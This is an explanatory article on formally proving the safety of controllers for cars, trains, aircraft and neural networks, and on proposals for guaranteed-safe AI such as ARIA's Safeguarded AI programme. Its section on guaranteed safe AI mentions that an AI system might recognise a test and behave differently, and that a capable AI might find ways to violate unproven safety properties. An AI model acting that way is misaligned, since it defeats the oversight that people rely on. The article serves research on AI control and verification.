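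The monitor detects a bad command before the machine carries it out, so the fallback can replace it, but it detects unexpected motion only after it has happened. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 metres per second with exactly 10 metres left, and the brakes decelerate it at 4 metres per second squared instead of 5. The monitor detects the difference at the next measurement, but the car needs 12.5 metres to stop and passes the light. The proof should therefore use a braking rate that the car is certain to achieve.

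If engineers don't know which of several models is right, they can run the monitors for all of them and allow only actions that every monitor accepts. The system then stays safe as long as one of the models is correct (Platzer 2019, *The Logical Path to Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*).

In the train simulations, the monitor raised an alarm when the existing controller, run without its safety margin, passed the last safe braking point at 5,368 feet. The simulation did not act on the alarm, so the train braked too late and was still moving at 7.8 feet per second when it reached its limit. Braking at the alarm would have stopped it in time.

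### From real numbers to machine code

Monitors use exact real numbers, but processors round. In ordinary binary floating-point arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly larger than 0.3. An equation such as the ball's would fail even for a perfect ball, and a test such as the car's could pass when it should narrowly fail. For an inequality, the program can round the available distance down and the required distance up, so that rounding errors can only make the car brake slightly early. Somebody still has to prove that the program does this and that the compiler translates it correctly.

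VeriPhy, which Bohrer and colleagues published in 2018, automates this part. It turns a model verified in KeYmaera X and its ModelPlex monitors into machine code for common processors, through steps that theorem provers check. One step uses CakeML, a programming language whose compiler has been proved correct. The resulting small program wraps the unverified controller, replaces unsafe commands, and raises an alarm if the motion departs from the model.

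Kabra and colleagues name VeriPhy as the next step for their train controller, whose proof and simulations do not cover rounding in a real onboard computer.

VeriPhy generates new code from a model, but often the code already exists and must be proved safe together with the physics. Provers for ordinary software handle the details of a language such as Java, including errors, shared memory and integers of limited size, but they cannot reason about differential equations. KeYmaera X can, but it does not handle those language details.

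Integer overflow can matter even for the car. Suppose a Java controller measures distance, speed and acceleration in hundredths and computes 2b(m − x) as a 32-bit integer. With b = 5, the product exceeds the largest such integer, about 2.1 billion, once the stop sign is more than about 21 kilometres away. The result then turns negative, and the car brakes on an empty road. A proof in KeYmaera X would miss this error because numbers there have no upper limit.

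Heterogeneous dynamic logic, by Teuber and colleagues, combines the two kinds of proof. In their example from the section on loops, a Java controller for a car at a stop sign, the Java method and the differential equation are in one program inside one loop, and a single formula expresses the safety claim. Engineers can also verify each part separately and then argue informally that the results fit together.

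Teuber and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to check the rules that join the Java code to the physics. They also proved a relative completeness theorem. Under the usual assumptions, reasoning about the combination is no harder than reasoning about the code, the physics and the data they share.

### What no proof covers

If a position sensor is wrong by at most 1 metre, the car can act as if the light were 1 metre closer, and the proof still holds. Platzer notes that controller error can provably be reduced to zero, but only if sensor errors are within known limits. He considers establishing those limits the real open problem. No margin in the braking test helps if a camera misses a pedestrian, because the camera's output then shows nobody there rather than a slightly wrong distance.

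**Physics outside the model.** Every model leaves something out, and an engineer has to judge whether the omission matters. The ACAS X proof assumes that the intruder, the other aircraft, flies straight. Its pilot may not, so *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) turns the model into a game in which the intruder makes its own decisions. The game removes that assumption but has its own limits on what the aircraft can do. A monitor can detect a failed assumption, as with the weak brakes, but it cannot always repair the consequences.

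A proof can be valid but establish the wrong claim. Ishii proved that the Autoware controller keeps the car close to its planned path and brings it to the next point at about the right speed. The theorem does not cover obstacles, and Ishii leaves collision avoidance to future work. If the planning software put a path through a parked lorry, the controller could follow it and still satisfy the theorem. The first claim proved about ACAS X was too strict, and the researchers learned this only when they showed their results to the designers. KeYmaera X had accepted the proof, but it could not detect that the claim was the wrong one.

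## What does this mean for guaranteed safe AI?

Some AI researchers want proofs of this kind for AI systems in general, including those that drive cars, design molecules or run power grids. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) gave these proposals a common name and structure in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They argue that tests can reveal dangerous behaviour but can't rule it out, and that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Above some level of risk, they want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety.

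### World model, specification, verifier

A guaranteed safe AI system comes with three further components, and the car at the stop light already has all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues give a scale for each component, from no safety to the most safety they can imagine.

| Component | What it is | For the car | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | How actions affect the world | The differential equation and the reaction time | None needed, because the claim holds in every possible world |
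| Safety specification | Which effects are acceptable | `x ≤ m` | Everything people might want, in every context |
| Verifier | Evidence that the system meets the specification in the model | A proof in KeYmaera X | A proof short enough for people to read |

The world model can allow more than one outcome. Formally, it assigns to each state and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next. dL uses a simple case, a set of possible outcomes without probabilities, when it doesn't fix how long a motion lasts. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people the same way. The model would allow every behaviour within certain limits instead of predicting what a person will do, and the proof would have to cover all of those behaviours.

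Setting wider limits on how people might move restricts the robot more. The robot from the previous section, moving at 2 metres per second, needs 2.5 metres of free space if people walk at up to 1.5 metres per second. If the model also allows for people who run at 10 metres per second, the robot needs 11 metres and could hardly move in a busy room.

Dalrymple and colleagues treat control engineering as an area where the approach already works. They call writing safety specifications routine there, citing Paulo Tabuada's textbook on hybrid systems. One of their examples of work with hand-built world models is the verification of a racing car controlled by a neural network. They cite none of the work on dL, but their plan for self-driving cars resembles ModelPlex. Monitors check whether the world model's assumptions still hold, and a backup system takes over if they don't.

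### Proof-carrying code

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that the hardware of powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, meaning programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. Drones, DNA synthesisers and chip factories would likewise act only after checking a proof. Neural networks could still discover algorithms, which other software would then turn into ordinary code that is easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a toy example in which a program extracted Python code for addition from a trained network. The researchers then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the code adds any numbers correctly.

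Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they thought the really hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof. They mention loop invariants as hints that Dafny's users have to supply in complex cases, and they expect AI to take over such work. They cite no research on hybrid systems, although many of the systems they want to secure are moving machines, including robots, drones and a plane designed not to fly into buildings.

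They also argue that proofs are the only guaranteed way to control a very capable AI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in all models has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so they conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and a capable enough AI may find it.

The conclusion is right for a computer on its own, since a proof could check every state one by one, though it might be impossibly long. It doesn't extend to dL models of moving machines, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules out a complete set of proof rules for them. Tegmark and Omohundro propose approximating physical systems as computations and bounding the error, which they list as an open challenge.

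### The British programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple designed. The original plan, from early 2024, had three strands: a common language for world models, specifications and proofs; AI systems trained to use it; and applications. ARIA planned to demonstrate the work on cyber-physical systems. It also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification.

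Much of this changed within about six months. In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the main phase of the AI training strand and moved its £18 million to the tools. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he now expected ordinary commercial models to gain the necessary skills anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned call for cyber-physical applications and focused on cybersecurity instead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress had disproved the assumption that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director.

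In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme, which runs until the end of 2027, now aims to make society more resilient by letting large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and models. A later version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page announces £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware correct, including code on millions of Android devices.

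Control of physical systems remains a longer-term goal. The planned modelling language should express hybrid automata, which are hybrid systems drawn as diagrams. Ammann also lists barrier functions and Lyapunov functions among the certificates the language should support, so invariants would be among the available proof tools.

### A neural network inside a proved envelope

The most complete example of such a guarantee for a learned controller comes from research on dL. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, present a method called VerSAILLE:

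1. Someone proves a control envelope safe in dL, using a loop invariant.
2. ModelPlex turns the envelope into a condition on the controller's inputs and outputs.
3. A program checks that the neural network meets this condition for every input that satisfies the invariant.
4. A theorem then guarantees that the machine stays safe with the network as its controller, however long it runs.

Their running example is a car that follows another on a straight road. The front car drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap, w the speed at which it closes and a the acceleration that the controller chooses (Teuber and colleagues use other signs and letters). The motion and the invariant are

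```
d′ = −w,  w′ = a
d > 0  ∧  w² ≤ 2bd
```

The invariant is the one for the car at the stop light, with the gap in place of the remaining road. The envelope always permits full braking, a = −b. It permits another acceleration, within the car's limits, if the gap will still be long enough when the controller next acts, at most ε later:

`(w + aε)²  <  2b(d − wε − aε²/2)`

If a car brakes gently and stops closing in before the controller next runs, the gap must also stay above zero throughout the interval, because the test above covers only the end of it.

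The experiments use b = 100 and ε = 0.1. If the gap is 5 and closes at 25, the invariant holds because 625 is less than 1,000. Keeping the speed constant is forbidden because the gap would shrink to 2.5, and 625 is not less than 500. Solving the inequality for a shows that the network must brake at more than about 21.6. Step 3 checks this for all gaps and speeds at once.

The check contains no differential equation. If the invariant holds and the network makes a choice that the envelope permits, the dL proof already shows that the invariant will hold at the next decision, and the same argument applies at each decision after that for as long as the car drives. To state this inside dL, Teuber and colleagues describe the network as a hybrid program that picks an arbitrary output and then tests whether it is the one the network computes.

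The theorem covers networks built piecewise from Noetherian functions, the class discussed earlier that includes the exponential. Step 3 is decidable for networks made of polynomial pieces.

The network's training also limits the guarantee. A network behaves unpredictably on inputs unlike its training data, so Teuber and colleagues add a test to the model that drops every run in which the gap or the speed leaves a given range. As with the tests in the first section, the proof doesn't cover the dropped runs. In the experiments, the guarantee no longer holds if the gap grows beyond 100.

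### Checking the network

Existing programs for verifying neural networks accept only linear conditions with a simple logical form. The condition for the car contains squares, and the one for aircraft combines up to 112 comparisons. Teuber and colleagues therefore wrote N³V, a program that works in three stages.

It first encloses each curve between straight lines, which gives linear conditions that are slightly too strict. It then divides the inputs into regions where the same conditions apply, so that it doesn't analyse the network repeatedly for the same inputs. In the largest aircraft problem, this left about 19,000 questions, while a simple expansion could have produced up to 39 trillion. Finally, it checks each apparent violation, since some are caused only by the straight-line approximation. The networks consist of ReLU units, so around any one violation the network is linear, and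 an exact solver can decide the original question using only the network's few inputs as variables.

**Following a car.** Teuber and colleagues trained a network with four layers of 64 units by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. N³V found that about 3 percent of the network's inputs led to unsafe actions. One unsafe region included a state close to the one in the example above, and a simulation from there ended in a crash. They retrained the network, starting more of the practice runs in the unsafe regions. After two rounds it was safe except at gaps below 0.08, where an emergency brake can take over. N³V took 70 to 277 seconds to check the improved network, depending on how it approximated the curves.

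They compared N³V with four tools that follow the car and the network together through time. These tools only had to handle a tiny part of the states:

| Tool | Share of states | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| N³V | Nearly all | 124 seconds | Safe without time limit |
| NNV | 0.009 percent | 711 seconds | Safe for 0.1 seconds |
| JuliaReach, CORA, POLAR | 0.009 percent | | No answer |

The comparison favours N³V, because its time excludes finding the invariant and proving the envelope. That work is needed only once, but the other tools don't need it at all. Six general-purpose solvers that received the network's condition directly also failed, because they ran out of memory, reached the 12-hour limit or stopped without a result.

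Julian and colleagues had trained neural networks, each with 270 units, to give pilots collision-avoidance advice like that of ACAS X. Teuber and colleagues analyzed these networks for intruders in level flight, reusing the envelope and invariant that Jeannin and colleagues had proved for ACAS X. They obtained a separate result for each advisory that the pilot may already be following. N³V proved that the networks' further advice is safe after "do not climb" and "do not descend", taking 21 and 17 minutes. After each of the six stronger advisories, the further advice can be unsafe. Listing all the unsafe regions took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case and produced between 5,259 and 49,428 of them.

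In one case, a pilot is already following advice to climb when the network issues an advisory to descend, and a near collision follows six seconds later. The two positive results don't extend to intruders that climb or descend. For those, the researchers found counterexamples even after the mild advisories.

A third network learned to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. It flew 30,000 steps without a crash, and the researchers expected to prove it safe or nearly safe, but N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. These actions lead to trouble only after particular sequences of gusts, which random wind almost never produces. Testing had therefore shown that the network was good on average but revealed little about the worst case.

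The largest network in these experiments had 270 units, and the worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of units, so nobody can check a large language model this way. The highway networks in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) also choose among only a few driving actions.

### Learning inside the envelope

An envelope can also protect a machine whose controller is too large to verify or is still changing, if a ModelPlex monitor checks the controller's actions while the machine runs. Researchers call this shielding. Justified Speculative Control, an earlier method based on dL, uses such monitors for reinforcement learning. Shielding can also work during training, so that the controller learns to choose permitted actions.

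VerSAILLE checks the network before the machine runs and shows where the network would break the rules. Shielding suits the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, which requires only that the AI's outputs pass the verifier, however developers produced the AI. With either method, the difficult part is constructing the envelope.

### Will AI make proofs cheap?

Tegmark and Omohundro treat finding a proof as a search problem. A proof is a string of symbols, and the number of possible strings grows exponentially with length, but a program of about 300 lines can check whether a given string is a proof. They expect AI to master this search as it mastered chess and Go. Splitting a proof in the middle makes the search much smaller. If each symbol has two possibilities, there are about a trillion strings of 40 symbols, but searching for two halves of 20 symbols separately involves only about two million.

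The saving depends on knowing which statement belongs in the middle. For a control loop that statement is the invariant, so by their argument invariants still have to be found, and finding them matters more. They expect language models to propose such intermediate goals, as GPT-5 did for the hybrid systems in an earlier section.

Dalrymple and colleagues also address the worry that a powerful prover might itself be dangerous. They suggest that developers could train it only on mathematics and computer science and let it interact only with a proof checker. It would then know little about the outside world.

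Recent developments support the proponents on this point. In a comment under *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro correctly predicted that by 2026 AI would prove theorems at the level of a human with a PhD. ARIA cancelled its training strand for a similar reason.

Young objects in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of a system's task of checking what its own outputs mean are NP-complete, so no known method solves all cases quickly. This worst-case result shows that some instances will be hard, but not whether designers can avoid them. Quantifier elimination has a far worse worst-case complexity, and KeYmaera X still uses it daily.

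### Can anyone model the world well enough?

The critics mostly accept that computers can find proofs, but doubt there will be anything suitable to prove. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he adds, we could rarely measure the starting conditions accurately enough for strong guarantees.

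Biology is the hardest case. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to operate only with a proof of safety. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that such proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He points out that nobody knows what much of human RNA does, and that a proof would also need quantum chemistry.

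*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who fears that a proof of safety could lose its relevance when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues have a good answer, which is that current theories are extremely accurate under known conditions, and the specification can require the system to stay within those conditions. But they acknowledge that even a perfect theory of physics wouldn't tell us whether a molecule is poisonous, because that depends on facts about human cells.

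Omohundro replies to Dickson that engineers should design systems they can verify. No algorithm can verify every program, but engineers need to verify only the programs they choose to build. The car envelope supports this reply, because the design forces every controller to meet one inequality, so nobody has to understand an arbitrary controller. Another commenter, who favours proof-carrying code, still found the proposals that Dickson criticises "wildly unrealistic". Omohundro's reply is strongest where the designer controls whatever matters for safety. It is weaker for a synthesis machine, because the designer can choose how the machine works but not how a virus infects people.

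Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the general objection, that the world is too complex to model, with three arguments:

- **The model can include its own uncertainty.** Suppose the chance that the model is wrong in any one step is at most δ. If the proof covers n steps, the system is safe with a probability of at least (1 − δ)ⁿ.
- **A dangerous AI needs good models too.** To carry out complicated plans reliably, it must be able to predict the world. So if AI can become that dangerous, accurate world models must be possible.
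- **Every approach makes assumptions.** Any method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world. A world model only makes them explicit.

The formula in the first argument shows how quickly a guarantee can weaken. If a controller acts ten times a second and the model fails with a probability δ of one in a million per step, the guaranteed probability of safety is about 96 percent after an hour and 42 percent after a day. An invariant covers unlimited time within the model, but the guaranteed probability tends to zero if the controller runs indefinitely. Someone also has to justify the value of δ, which a proof can't supply.

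The second argument is weaker than it looks. A planner needs accurate predictions only along its chosen path and can correct errors on the way, but a safety proof needs limits on everything that could happen, including what nobody intends. For example, people drive well without being able to write down such limits.

The third argument is correct, and it is a good reason to write assumptions down so that regulators and outside experts can challenge them, as they do for nuclear plants. But the argument doesn't resolve Dickson's doubt about whether the resulting guarantee would be strong.

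### Can anyone state what safe means?

For the car, the safety condition is a single inequality. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that the condition is much harder to specify for a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. One could look for something measurable that usually accompanies harm, but a system that optimises strongly may find cases where harm occurs without it.

Dalrymple and colleagues sketch a definition of harm that scores each outcome from 0 to 1 by how good it is. An action harms someone if the outcome is worse than a default level and another action would have led to a better outcome. Suppose a treatment leaves a patient at 0.5 and another would have left the patient at 0.8. The treatment did harm if the default is 0.7, but not if it is 0.4. Somebody has to choose the default and the scores, and the verdict depends on them. They call the definition a starting point and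 say that applying it in a complex world model would be a challenge.

One proposal is to specify whole systems instead of their parts. Nobody can write down exactly which images show a pedestrian, but it is easy to write that a self-driving car must not hit one. This makes the specification simpler but the world model harder to build, because the proof has to relate camera images to actual pedestrians.

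Tegmark and Omohundro answer that much useful work doesn't need a definition of harm. For example, they consider it easy to specify that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. But Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware, and they cite research on Rowhammer, an attack that changes data in memory by repeatedly reading neighbouring cells. The software proof was correct but relied on an inaccurate model of memory. Both groups therefore want proofs to cover the chips as well.

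Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on AI safety. He also argues that a plan to build it instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's move to cybersecurity brings the two sides closer in practice, because it is much easier to specify what a firewall should do than to specify the absence of harm. ARIA's stated reasons for the move are urgency and faster feedback, not the difficulty of modelling, and Ammann still plans to return to physical systems.

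Ammann also partly agrees with the critics. She writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". ARIA therefore funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions in specifications, and research on whose preferences a specification should reflect.

### Which parts of the invariant diagnosis carry over

If an AI system controls a machine whose motion engineers can describe with equations, the difficulty of proving it safe lies in the same place as in the earlier sections. In VerSAILLE, finding the invariant was the step that required insight into the physics. The aircraft networks needed no new invariant, because the one from the ACAS X proof did not depend on how the controller worked.

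The software that ARIA now wants to verify still needs loop invariants, but it involves no motion and so needs no differential invariants. Its data are mostly whole numbers and structures built from them, so the arithmetic left at the end of a proof is undecidable.

Guarantees that involve probabilities need a different kind of invariant. Ammann's list of certificates includes supermartingales, quantities whose expected value never increases. Suppose a machine's temperature rises by one degree in a step with probability 1/3 and otherwise falls by one degree. It starts at 0, and 10 is unsafe. Let x be the temperature and consider

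`V = 2ˣ / 1024`

In each step V doubles with probability 1/3 and halves with probability 2/3, so its expected value stays the same (2/3 + 1/3 = 1). V starts at 1/1024 and equals 1 at the unsafe temperature. If a quantity is never negative and its expected value never increases, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. The chance of ever reaching 10 degrees is therefore at most 1 in 1,024, however long the system runs. As with a loop invariant, someone has to come up with V, but checking it then takes only one line.

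All of this assumes we have a model and a safety condition. The completeness theorems apply to a formula that contains both, so they can't show that either is right. A proof attempt can expose a missing assumption, as it did for the bouncing ball that was losing speed, but only one about quantities already in the model.

In DNA order screening, one of the examples that Dalrymple and colleagues give, a program receives a sequence and accepts or rejects it. This needs no invariant because there is no control loop or continuous motion to reason about. The specification requires the program to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen, and the world model has to describe how molecular structure causes disease. If biologists had that model, checking a sequence might be a routine calculation.
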